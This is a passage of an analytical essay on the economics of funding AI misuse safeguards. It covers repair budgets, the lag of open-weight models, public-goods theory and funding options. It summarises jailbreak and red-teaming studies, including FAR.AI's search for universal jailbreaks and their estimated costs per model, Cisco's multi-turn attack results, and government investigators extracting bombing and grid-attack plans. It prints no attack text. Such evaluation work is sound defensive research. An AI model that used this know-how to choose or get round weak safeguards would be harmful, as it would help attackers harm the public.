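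Automated testing tools also help attackers, who need only one success and can choose the developer that tests least. A small company might never run the searches its attackers run. Automation therefore seems likely to favour developers that test continuously and act on the results, and to hurt those that test once before launch.

Even for the first group, the savings would be modest at first. Halving the cost of all 12 repairs would cut our developer's bill by $2.4 million, or 8%. The larger savings would come from automating some of the standing staff's work, such as the first review of flagged conversations. A cautious developer would keep the full repair budget until it saw the cost falling in its own records.

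### How long the spending stays useful

A developer can keep repairing a safeguard for as long as it sells the model, but the safeguard becomes less useful once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published in August by the research organisation RAND, sets out a framework for this problem. After one developer has shown that an AI capability is possible, others can usually reproduce it for less and less money as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and know-how spreads. As the cost falls, more potential users find the capability worth the cost, even if the rules stay the same.

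Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce at first and the cost halves every year. Ten organisations willing to pay $50 million could justify reproducing it after one year, a hundred willing to pay $10 million after a little over three years, and a thousand willing to pay $1 million after nearly seven. A control that doubled the cost would delay each group by a year but wouldn't stop any of them. Sytsma draws the same conclusion about export controls and rules on access to cloud computing, which can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

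He argues that governments can extend that time with enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of people to watch increases. The same test is useful for a safeguards budget. One repaired classifier works against everybody who copies a jailbreak, so its cost hardly depends on how many people try it. The cost of investigating accounts by hand grows with the number of suspicious accounts. If ten of our developer's 40 staff did that work and the number of suspicious accounts doubled each year, the developer would need 80 investigators after three years, and their cost would rise from $5 million to $40 million.

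Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time gained an adaptation buffer, a term the UK AI Security Institute also uses. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so only a few companies can build them, while any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

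Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it becomes widely available. Society can use the time to secure critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasting would start the buffer earlier, and modest limits on access would delay its end. Toner admits that very fast progress could leave too little time, especially if several threats arrived at once.

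The UK AI Security Institute expects protecting every system with a given capability to get steadily harder. It therefore values safeguards on the leading models for delaying misuse, even though they won't stop all of it.

### The lag behind the leading models

The most practical measure of the buffer is how long an open-weight model takes to match a hosted one. In its December 2025 report, the institute put the general lag at four to eight months. The lower figure came from a broad index of benchmarks, and the upper one from tests of how long a task a model can complete. The estimates may differ because developers of open models concentrated on the popular benchmarks, or because their models are worse at long tasks.

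Cyber misuse has since become easier to judge. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

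The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a result that looks more reassuring. The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. Both findings can be true because, when the leading models improve quickly, an open model can match one from seven months ago and still be far behind today's.

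An open model's safeguards do little to stop misuse of the abilities it does have. Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without objecting. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark. So a determined attacker who wants something both models can do has little reason to spend $14,000 on a jailbreak.

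### How many years to budget for

If open models continue to catch up in four to seven months, safeguards against a particular cyber capability do most of their good in about the first half-year after launch. This changes which investments are worth making. Suppose protecting one new capability costs *K* to set up and *M* a year to maintain, and the protection stays useful for *Y* years. It pays for itself if the harm it prevents each year is worth more than:

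*M* + *K* ÷ *Y*

A safeguard that costs $5 million to set up and $3 million a year to maintain must prevent at least $5.5 million of harm a year to break even if it stays useful for two years. That figure rises to $13 million if it stays useful for six months, and $18 million for four months. A developer facing a short lag should therefore prefer safeguards that it can build quickly or reuse for the next model.

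A short buffer makes repair speed more important, though. A bypass that stays open for ten days is open for about 3% of a year but 8% of a four-month buffer. An extra month can also be worth more when the buffer is short. If power companies need nine months to secure their systems and the buffer lasts seven, one more month cuts the time they are exposed from two months to one. If they had already finished, the extra month would be worth very little.

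Each safeguard is needed only briefly, but the developer will still need its team after six months. By then it will probably have launched a better model, with new abilities that open models can't yet match. The developer can relax some of its old restrictions, which would reduce wrongful refusals, and move the staff on to the new ones. The 40 people are therefore a continuing cost for as long as the company stays ahead of open models.

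A sensible plan is to fund the team for three years, set the repair and testing budgets one year at a time, and expect a safeguard for a particular cyber capability to justify its cost within six months. In the illustrative budget, three years of staffing costs $60 million. It would be unwise to promise detailed figures much further ahead, because the measured cyber lag shortened by two or three months in about a year.

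The developer should repeat the calculation whenever an open-weight model catches up, because another dollar may then prevent more harm if spent outside the model. Sytsma recommends using the time gained to build defences around the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI capability has spread. In biology, those could include synthetic DNA, which suppliers can screen regardless of which model the buyer used.

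## Working out who benefits and who will underpay

Even a developer that can easily afford the upkeep in the illustrative budget may spend too little on it, because most of the harm that safeguards prevent would fall on other people. The shortfall depends on how much of the harm the developer would bear and how its efforts combine with those of other developers.

### What one developer will buy

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson set out the standard condition for supplying a public good efficiently. Supply should rise until the marginal benefits to everyone, added together, equal the marginal cost:

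*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*

The marginal benefit of a safeguard is what one person gains from slightly more of it, and the marginal cost is what that extra amount costs to supply. One safeguard protects everybody at once, so people's marginal benefits add up. A developer acting alone stops adding protection when its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, even if the combined benefit to everyone is still higher than that cost.

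For example, a developer could spend $10 million on an improvement that would prevent $40 million of expected harm, $6 million of which the developer would bear. The developer would lose $4 million by paying for the improvement, so it would decline, even though society would gain $30 million. This improvement is the second in the table's series of four. Each costs $10 million, and the developer bears 15% of the harm throughout.

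| Improvement | Harm prevented | Developer's share | Developer's net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | $15 million | $5 million | $90 million |
| Second | $40 million | $6 million | –$4 million | $30 million |
| Third | $15 million | $2.25 million | –$7.75 million | $5 million |
| Fourth | $5 million | $0.75 million | –$9.25 million | –$5 million |

The developer buys one improvement, but Samuelson's condition calls for three, so society misses out on $35 million. Because the developer receives only 15% of the benefit, it pays only for work that prevents more than $6.67 of harm per dollar spent. The two-year cyber safeguard in the previous section had to prevent $5.5 million of harm a year to break even for society, but this developer would want it to prevent about $37 million a year.

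Samuelson's sum should also include honest users' losses, as negative benefits. If the second improvement also blocked enough legitimate work to cost users $35 million, society would gain only $5 million from spending $10 million, so it shouldn't fund the improvement either. A developer that ignores its users' losses could therefore make a classifier too strict while spending too little on testing and repairs.

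All these shares are invented, and no market reveals the real ones, because most of the people a safeguard protects never buy it. Researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and a dozen or so other institutions examine how well this sort of economics fits AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). They expect markets to undersupply safety, since a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but can't capture the full benefit. Each company may also spend less on safety in the hope of benefiting from what others spend, which economists call free riding.

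### How developers' efforts combine

Free riding is worse for some public goods than for others. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes three ways that individual contributions can determine how much of a public good is supplied. In a total-effort case, the contributions are added together, as when neighbours fill sandbags for a shared heap. In a weakest-link case, such as a chain, only the smallest contribution counts. In a best-shot case, only the largest counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

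Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three cases to computer systems. Each participant *i* chooses an effort *x*ᵢ, which costs *c*ᵢ per unit, and gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. Its expected payoff is:

*P*(*F*) × *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ

*P* is the probability that the system works, and *F* is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts, depending on the case.

Suppose a misuse incident would cost developer A $20 million, B $8 million and C $2 million, and a unit of effort costs $1 million. With no effort an incident is certain, and each unit cuts the chance to about 37% of what it was (after *F* units, the chance is *e*^(−*F*)). Each developer stops paying when the chance falls to the cost of a unit divided by its own loss, which is 5% for A, 12.5% for B and 50% for C.

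Under total effort, A buys three units and brings the chance down to 5%. B and C would have stopped long before that, so they pay nothing. Varian finds that, in general, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. That may be the wrong participant, because another might have done the work more cheaply.

In the weakest-link case, A gains nothing by doing more than C, and C stops at 50%. Varian notes that the developers could also stay at any lower level of effort, because nobody wants to be the first to raise it. If they choose in turn and can see each other's effort, they reach the best of these outcomes, which is still limited to C's 50%.

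The table compares these results with the chance of an incident that would be best for the three developers together, and with the chance that would be best for everyone if an incident also cost the public $270 million. It repeats the calculation for three developers with $10 million at stake each.

| Case | Developers decide separately | Best for the three developers | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
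| Total effort, unequal stakes | 5% | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| Total effort, equal stakes | 10% | 3.3% | 0.33% |
| Weakest link, unequal stakes | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Weakest link, equal stakes | 10% | 10% | 1% |

When the stakes are equal, developers in the weakest-link case choose exactly what is best for the three of them, because none can gain by leaving the work to the others. This is why Hirshleifer found that underprovision is usually milder in weakest-link cases. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* supports this with experiments in which people free rode least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot case.

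Neither condition behind that result holds for AI misuse, because developers' stakes differ and most of the people at risk are not developers. Three identical developers accept a 10% chance of an incident, when 1% would be best once the public's losses are counted.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, but best shot can turn out worse. If B moves first and buys two units, A can't add to them, because only the largest effort counts. A would have to buy all three units itself. It is better off accepting B's level, so the chance of an incident stays at about 12.5% instead of falling to 5%.

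Reliability also depends on the number of developers. Varian finds that when participants' costs differ, adding more participants makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, since each newcomer might be the weakest yet.

### Sorting the parts of upkeep

| Part of upkeep | Closest case | What to expect if developers act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Published defence methods | Best shot | One or two large developers do the research and the rest wait |
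| Shared reports of bypasses | Total effort | Whoever has most at stake does most of the searching |
| Protection against an attacker who can switch models | Weakest link | The least protected model that can do the job sets the level |

Defence methods are a best-shot public good, because one good method can serve every developer and a second-best method adds little. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published methods that cut the cost of classifiers, even though theory predicts that free riding is worst for this kind of good. A large developer can justify the research by its own savings alone, as the earlier worked example showed. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for parties that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. The greater risk is that a developer does the research but keeps it secret, since publishing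 also helps its competitors. The best-shot description applies only to the method, because each developer must still fit it to its own models.

Reports of bypasses come closer to the total-effort case, since each new one adds to what all developers know. But duplicates add nothing, and a report helps only developers whose models have the same weakness. By Varian's reasoning, one or two companies with a lot to lose would find most of the bypasses, and the others would read the reports but contribute few of their own. A company might also report less once it saw a competitor searching hard.

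Someone who can switch models has less use for the average strength of safeguards. For an attacker who wants a particular kind of help, the cost of getting it is:

the smallest value of *b*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ among the models that can give it

Here *b*ᵢ is the cost of getting past model *i*'s safeguards and *s*ᵢ is the cost of switching to that model, including the risk of getting caught. How closely this resembles a weakest link depends on how much *b*ᵢ varies between models, how small the *s*ᵢ are, and how many models can give the help.

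### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, FAR.AI, July 2026) is the best public evidence on the first of those questions. It tested four leading models with the same 1,500 attacks, which combined known techniques. A computer assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests that language models had generated, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they screened in stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. They tested the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least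 75% of them.

| Model | Found by random search | Found by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The first two costs are averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work. Finding one that works would then take more than 330 tries on average. The limit depends on the size of the search, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

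The gap probably reflects lasting differences between the companies, because the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

Biology was an exception, as random search found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain, but the technical report counts any attack that works in at least one domain, and its biology results show that this attack did not work in all of them. All four companies also screen biology heavily. The table shows how many plainly harmful requests, sent without any jailbreak, their systems blocked before the model began to answer.

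| Model | Biological requests blocked | Cyber requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 0% |

Early blocking doesn't fully explain how well a model withstands attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only about 1% of chemical requests this way and still withstood every attack, because a model's own refusals and later checks also stop attacks. But the biology results show that competing developers can all maintain fairly high protection in the same domain, including the developer with the weakest safeguards.

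### How far to trust the ranking

The dollar figures depend heavily on assumptions about how an attacker searches. For cyber misuse on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's simple average is $24. Timm and colleagues also estimate $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and then confirms the best, and $954 for one who fully tests every candidate. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions they tried. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are useful for comparing how hard the models are to break but are not market prices.

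Other caveats mostly suggest that the tests understate the danger. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more effective against strong defences but cost more. Their automated grader missed about 24% of the answers that people judged to be successful jailbreaks, but wrongly counted only about 2% of the unsuccessful ones as successful. The tests may also overstate the danger in some ways, because the researchers didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped a real attacker, and experts disagreed about whether some of the chemical and explosives requests were clearly harmful.

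FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could correct factual errors. The published report contains no reply from any of them, and the news coverage doesn't appear to include one either.

Other tests suggest that the ranking depends on what testers do. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 closed models in the spring, first with single messages and then with longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single messages but best in conversation, where about 8% of attacks succeeded. The figure was 11% to 16% for Anthropic's models, 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Switching that mode on roughly halved the model's failures. The Google and xAI models therefore did badly in both companies' tests,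 although Cisco tested older versions.

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found less difference between companies. They asked the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini available in spring 2026 for help with either a bombing or an attack on the power grid. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first, but each produced a viable plan in under 12 hours. These models were older than those FAR.AI tested, and the investigators needed only one plan from each, which is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak. Still, an attacker who needs only one plan may be able to get it even from a well-defended company's model.

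The ranking may also have changed since July. In December the company Gray Swan published tests of newer models, which iAfrica described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google was near the bottom of FAR.AI's ranking, but in Gray Swan's tests its latest models did best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in material they were processing. That is a different problem from users who ask for harmful help, so it doesn't overturn FAR.AI's result, though it does show that a company's rank can depend on what is tested.

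### Do attackers really switch?

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) concludes from its results that when one model refuses, an attacker can move to the next. If that were always true, further work on the best-protected models would not make it any harder to misuse abilities that all four models share. Doubling the cost of breaking Fable 5 would leave the cheapest route at $58. Bringing Grok 4.5 up to Fable 5's level would raise the lowest cost only to $278, because Gemini 3.1 Pro would then be the cheapest to break.

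FAR.AI measured how the models differ, though, and didn't observe any attackers switching between them. It also says a refused attacker might give up or attract attention before finding a weaker model. Either would make the strong models' safeguards more useful.

For example, suppose that after each refusal 30% of attackers give up, monitoring catches 10%, and the other 60% try another model. There are four models, which attackers try in random order, and a weak model always helps them while a strong one never does. The share of attackers who get help is 100% with four weak models, 90% with three, 76% with two, 54% with one and zero with none. Repairing a weak model always reduces successful misuse, but the first repair reduces it by only 10 percentage points and the last by 54.

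Economists call this a weaker-link good, meaning that the smallest contribution still matters most but larger ones also count. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) uses a general formula that can represent such cases, which fall between a simple sum and a pure weakest link. *Transnational Public Goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) shows that suitable institutions can produce more cooperation on these goods than participants would reach on their own.

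An attacker who knows which model is weakest can skip the search. In the example, everyone who went straight to the one remaining weak model would get help, compared with 54% of those who searched at random. A public ranking may therefore make the problem worse until the companies at the bottom respond. FAR.AI withheld the details of its successful attacks, which limits that risk but doesn't remove it.

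The effort of switching is unlikely to deter many people by itself, since it takes only a new account and a few days' work, and the gap between models is about $14,000. The risk of detection could be a bigger deterrent if the first company's monitoring leads to more than a ban that the attacker can escape by going elsewhere.

Differences in ability are a stronger limit on the argument, because a model that is easy to break but can't do the job doesn't belong in the comparison. US officials told Axios in June that no model outside Anthropic's Mythos family had reached the level that worried them. If they were right, only Fable 5's safeguards mattered for its most dangerous cyber abilities, and the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 was irrelevant. For help that all four models can give, that price does matter, because an attacker could use Grok 4.5 instead. FAR.AI didn't measure whether a jailbroken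 Grok 4.5 would be as useful to an attacker as a jailbroken Fable 5, so its results can't show which kinds of help both models can give.

Open-weight models gain each new ability a few months after it first appears, and this adds another weak link. The weakest-link argument therefore applies most strongly to older abilities. To reduce misuse of older abilities, a funder should first help the developers with the weakest safeguards, or pay for defences outside the models. When only one company's model has a new ability, the money is better spent on that model's safeguards.

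### Why some developers pay anyway

If developers cared only about the weakest link, none would do much more than the least careful one. Anthropic and OpenAI have done far more than xAI, so they must have other reasons to pay. Someone could argue from this that safeguards are largely private goods and need little outside funding.

The private benefits can be large. A company with a reputation for safety may attract business customers and staff, and a company that prevents an incident avoids being sued over it. Regulators can also stop a company from selling its model. For the invented developer, a suspension as long as Fable 5's would cost about $25 million. If the $10 million improvement it declined earlier also cut the chance of such a suspension by 20 percentage points, that would be worth another $5 million. Its private benefit would rise from $6 million to $11 million, which is more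 than the improvement costs, so it would pay for the improvement without help.

But these motives encourage companies to prevent only some harms. A company's reputation suffers when people learn that its model helped an attacker, and often they won't, especially if the attacker used several models. A company concerned about its reputation also has more reason to make repairs that the public will hear about. xAI's recent progress fits that pattern, though it doesn't prove the motive. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better overall in the other four domains.

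Liability has a limit too, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 million. It could therefore bear as little as 1% of the expected harm from the worst disasters, which are the main reason for having these safeguards.

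The form of liability also matters. Varian finds that when safety depends on total effort, it is enough to make the participant who can prevent a failure most cheaply pay for the others' losses. In a weakest-link case, this rule fails because participants who expect full compensation have no reason to maintain their own link, and one neglected link is enough to cause a failure. Varian instead proposes a standard of due care, under which participants pay only if their own effort fell short of the standard. For AI developers, someone would have to define how much upkeep is enough.

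The government's control over whether a model can be sold has so far put the most pressure on the most capable model. The government suspended Fable 5. A month later, after Anthropic had added a classifier, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on it. Officials had reasons to focus on the model with the most dangerous abilities, but this pressure does little to improve less capable models with weaker safeguards.

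Private motives therefore reduce the shortfall most for well-known companies with a lot of business to lose, and for incidents that people can trace. The shortfall stays largest where a developer is less exposed to customers or regulators, or where the harm could exceed everything it owns.

### Doubts about calling safety a public good

Treating safety as everyone's concern can make it easier for individual companies to avoid responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could weaken the clear moral case for action by leading developers and the states where they operate. The weakest-link argument partly addresses this worry because it focuses on particular models, so Google and xAI can hardly treat FAR.AI's results as a problem for the whole world to solve.

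They also suggest that companies might invest less in safety research if others expected them to give the results away. This is a serious problem for defence methods, because one company's work can serve everyone. It matters less for repairs to a company's own classifier, because the company needs those repairs whether or not it shares what it learned.

A third doubt about sharing is that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so a government may not want foreign competitors to have it. Blomquist and colleagues count monitoring tools, testing procedures and incident response plans among the work that is easier to separate from capability, and most safeguard upkeep falls into those groups. Reports of bypasses carry a different risk, because a leaked report could show attackers how to get around a safeguard.

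Countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere may object that safety requirements slow their access to it. The paper compares this with climate negotiations, where poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their growth. If a stricter classifier blocks useful medical or security work in a country with few alternatives, users there are worse off even though they had no say in how strict it is.

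The paper offers concepts and research questions but doesn't estimate how much safety is missing or what it would cost. It advises matching the solution to the problem. Companies can do some safety work alone, and an international agreement on that work would waste time. Other work fails unless many companies take part. Developers can pay for their own classifiers and routine repairs, at least up to the level that protects their business. Pooling bypass reports and raising the standard of the weakest models depend on other companies too, so one developer can't guarantee either, even with a generous safeguards budget.

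## Choosing how to fund upkeep

A developer has to do most upkeep itself, because nobody else can retrain its classifiers or read its users' conversations. Governments and other companies can make the developer do more, take on some of the shared work, or pay part of the cost. The table compares six ways of doing so.

| Instrument | Part of upkeep it suits | How it fails | Who ends up paying |
|---|---|---|---|
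| Legal duty on each developer | Classifiers, monitoring and repairs | Developers meet the letter of an outdated standard | Developers, then customers through prices |
| Liability for harm | Precautions against harm that victims can trace | Misuse stays hidden, or the damage exceeds the company's assets | Developers and insurers; victims bear the rest |
| Industry pool | Bypass reports and shared tools | Companies stay out or contribute little | Member companies |
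| Levy (a compulsory charge) | Shared work and independent testing | The charge rewards the wrong behaviour, or the government spends the money elsewhere | Developers, then customers |
| Public grants | Research on new defences | The money runs out when the project ends | Taxpayers |
| Publicly run testing | Checks that need independence or secret information | Developers refuse access, or a government cuts the budget | Taxpayers |

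If a law only required developers to have a classifier, a developer could comply with one it hadn't retrained since launch. A duty to fix serious bypasses within a set time and then test again would be harder to meet without maintaining the safeguard. Either requirement would burden small companies most.

If a government charged developers a levy for each bypass found, they would have a reason to stop looking for bypasses. A levy set as a percentage of inference spending avoids that problem, but careless developers pay the same rate as careful ones. This kind of levy raises money for shared work but does not by itself improve anyone's safeguards.

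### Helping the weakest developer

Where attackers can switch models, it also matters which developer gets the help. In the earlier weakest-link example, an incident would cost developers A, B and C and the public a total of $300 million. Of the three developers, A has the most to lose and C the least, so C's choice to stop at a 50% chance of an incident sets the level of risk for everyone.

| Policy | Chance of an incident | Expected harm to everyone |
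|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | $150 million |
| Government pays half of A's costs | 50% | $150 million |
| Government pays half of C's costs | 25% | $75 million |
| Law requires enough effort from all three to reach 10% | 10% | $30 million |

The subsidy to A achieves nothing, because A already had no reason to do more than C. The subsidy to C costs the government about $0.7 million and halves the expected harm, since A and B gain by matching C's extra effort.

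The legal duty does more, but it leaves C about $0.8 million worse off. After paying for their own extra work, A gains $6.4 million and B gains $1.6 million, so they could compensate C in full and still keep about $7.2 million between them. This gives them a commercial reason to fund an industry pool that helps weak developers, although each would prefer the other to pay.

Paying the weakest developer could also reward neglect. A pool can limit this risk by offering tools and staff time rather than cash, and by ending the help after a fixed period. A subsidy to the strongest developer makes sense mainly for abilities that no other model has yet.

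### What public and industry bodies spend

The UK AI Security Institute has the clearest public budget. The British science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) planned £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The department describes this as enough to maintain current operations. But with 2% annual inflation, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy only what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

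In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spent that evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would have £100 million a year. Only part of this would go on misuse safeguards, because the institute also studies what AI systems can do and develops technical standards.

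British taxpayers pay for work that benefits people everywhere. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the prime minister's November 2026 offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries and to evaluate companies' models independently. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so a government that counted only the benefit to its own citizens would spend too little, just as a developer does.

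Public grants are much smaller than the institute's running costs. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the institute leads a £5 million programme offering up to £200,000 per project on subjects including misuse. At the staff costs assumed in the illustrative budget, £200,000 pays for one person for about six months. That may be enough to test an idea but not to keep a safeguard working.

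The industry's main body is the Frontier Model Forum. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). Its tax return labelled 2024, on the website Siviq, lists revenue of $2.0 million and expenses of $1.03 million. The Forum was very new then and may spend more now, but that revenue would have paid for only four of the 40 safeguards staff at our invented developer.

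The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules limit what it can do about developers with weak safeguards. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop or deploy leading models at scale and has a record of taking safety seriously. These conditions are reasonable for a group whose members share sensitive information, but they could exclude the developer that most needs it.

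The Forum also manages a separate research fund of more than $10 million, with money from its four founding companies and several philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund began in October 2023 and has made two rounds of grants. For the second round, it chose from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

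The fund's $10 million would cover four months of our developer's $30 million annual upkeep bill. The fund was never meant to pay for upkeep, and a research grant can produce a defence that many companies use. But grant holders couldn't safely build a service that depended on the fund for years. Its first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over.

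Developers pay rewards for reported bypasses out of their own budgets. Anthropic's top reward in the tests described earlier was $35,000, so twelve a year would cost $420,000, about 2% of our developer's staff bill. Reading the reports and repairing the flaws costs far more than the rewards. If a pool paid for rewards but not repairs, a small developer would learn of more flaws without getting any money to fix them.

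### Who pays for shared tools after release

A free safeguard saves a small developer the cost of building one, but somebody still has to update it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models that check content against a written policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety* reports that anyone may use and modify the models, and that changing the policy requires no retraining.

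Users are responsible for upkeep of the rules. Each company writes the policy it wants the model to apply, an approach that OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "bring-your-own-policy". OpenAI itself later released a ready-made set of policies for protecting teenagers in March 2026, as *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains. Users also pay for the computation, which may be considerable for a model that reasons about each case.

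Better rules won't help much if an attack makes the model misread a conversation. Someone then has to retrain it, and a small company may have neither the training examples nor the staff. OpenAI released the models as a preview, to gather feedback and improve their performance, which suggests it intends to keep working on them. But a company planning a three-year budget would need a firmer promise. The company should set aside money to replace the models or pay someone else to retrain them.

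Open release can also increase upkeep, because anyone can study an open-weight classifier without being watched. A company can keep its own policy secret, which helps a little, but it shouldn't rely on a public classifier as its only defence against serious misuse.

OpenAI's partner on the release was ROOST, a non-profit that builds and maintains free online safety tools. It started in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. Spread over four years, that would be $6.75 million a year, more than the cost of our developer's twelve repairs but much less than that of the developer's team.

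In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST announced a community it runs where users of gpt-oss-safeguard can compare results. ROOST can use this community to spread advice about weaknesses, but OpenAI remains the obvious organisation to retrain the original models. In 2026 ROOST also released Coop 1.0, a child-safety tool, and began work on AI guardrails with Mila, a Canadian research institute. ROOST's funders are in effect paying for the upkeep of these tools too.

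Most of this work concerns ordinary online safety rather than weapons or cyberattacks, but it still shows why shared upkeep suits smaller companies. After speaking to thousands of practitioners in 2025, ROOST reported that small and mid-size safety teams were overloaded and that policy was moving faster than tools. Such teams can't do much with free software that needs constant attention.

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework will also need upkeep. Members' fees can fund new versions of the scale, but each developer must pay its own staff to re-rate old bypasses.

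### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an example of a shared tool that many companies relied on but few paid to maintain. It is free software that encrypts internet connections, including those of a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed.

One computer could ask another to repeat a short message, to confirm the connection was still open. OpenSSL didn't check whether the message was as long as the request claimed. If it was shorter, the reply could include up to 64 kilobytes of other data from the computer's memory, such as passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and the internet company Netcraft estimated that it affected about half a million secure websites.

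Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote that month that OpenSSL usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. It also earned money from contract work, though never as much as $1 million in a year. Those customers paid for things they needed themselves, such as new features. Few had a reason to pay for a general code review, which might have caught Heartbleed.

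The publicity brought in about $9,000 in donations within a week or so. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, then set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies each promised it at least $100,000 a year for at least three years. The initiative soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit.

Each company's $100,000 was less than the cost of a senior engineer. The companies could have afforded it before Heartbleed, but they had been free riding until the flaw gave them a reason to act together.

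The initiative has since closed, and the Open Source Security Foundation took over its role in 2020. OpenSSL reorganised in 2024 into a foundation for non-commercial users and a corporation that sells support to businesses. Support contracts bring in money every year, which donations never reliably did. But paying customers may still draw staff towards their own needs and away from work that helps everyone.

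### The CVE catalogue's near miss

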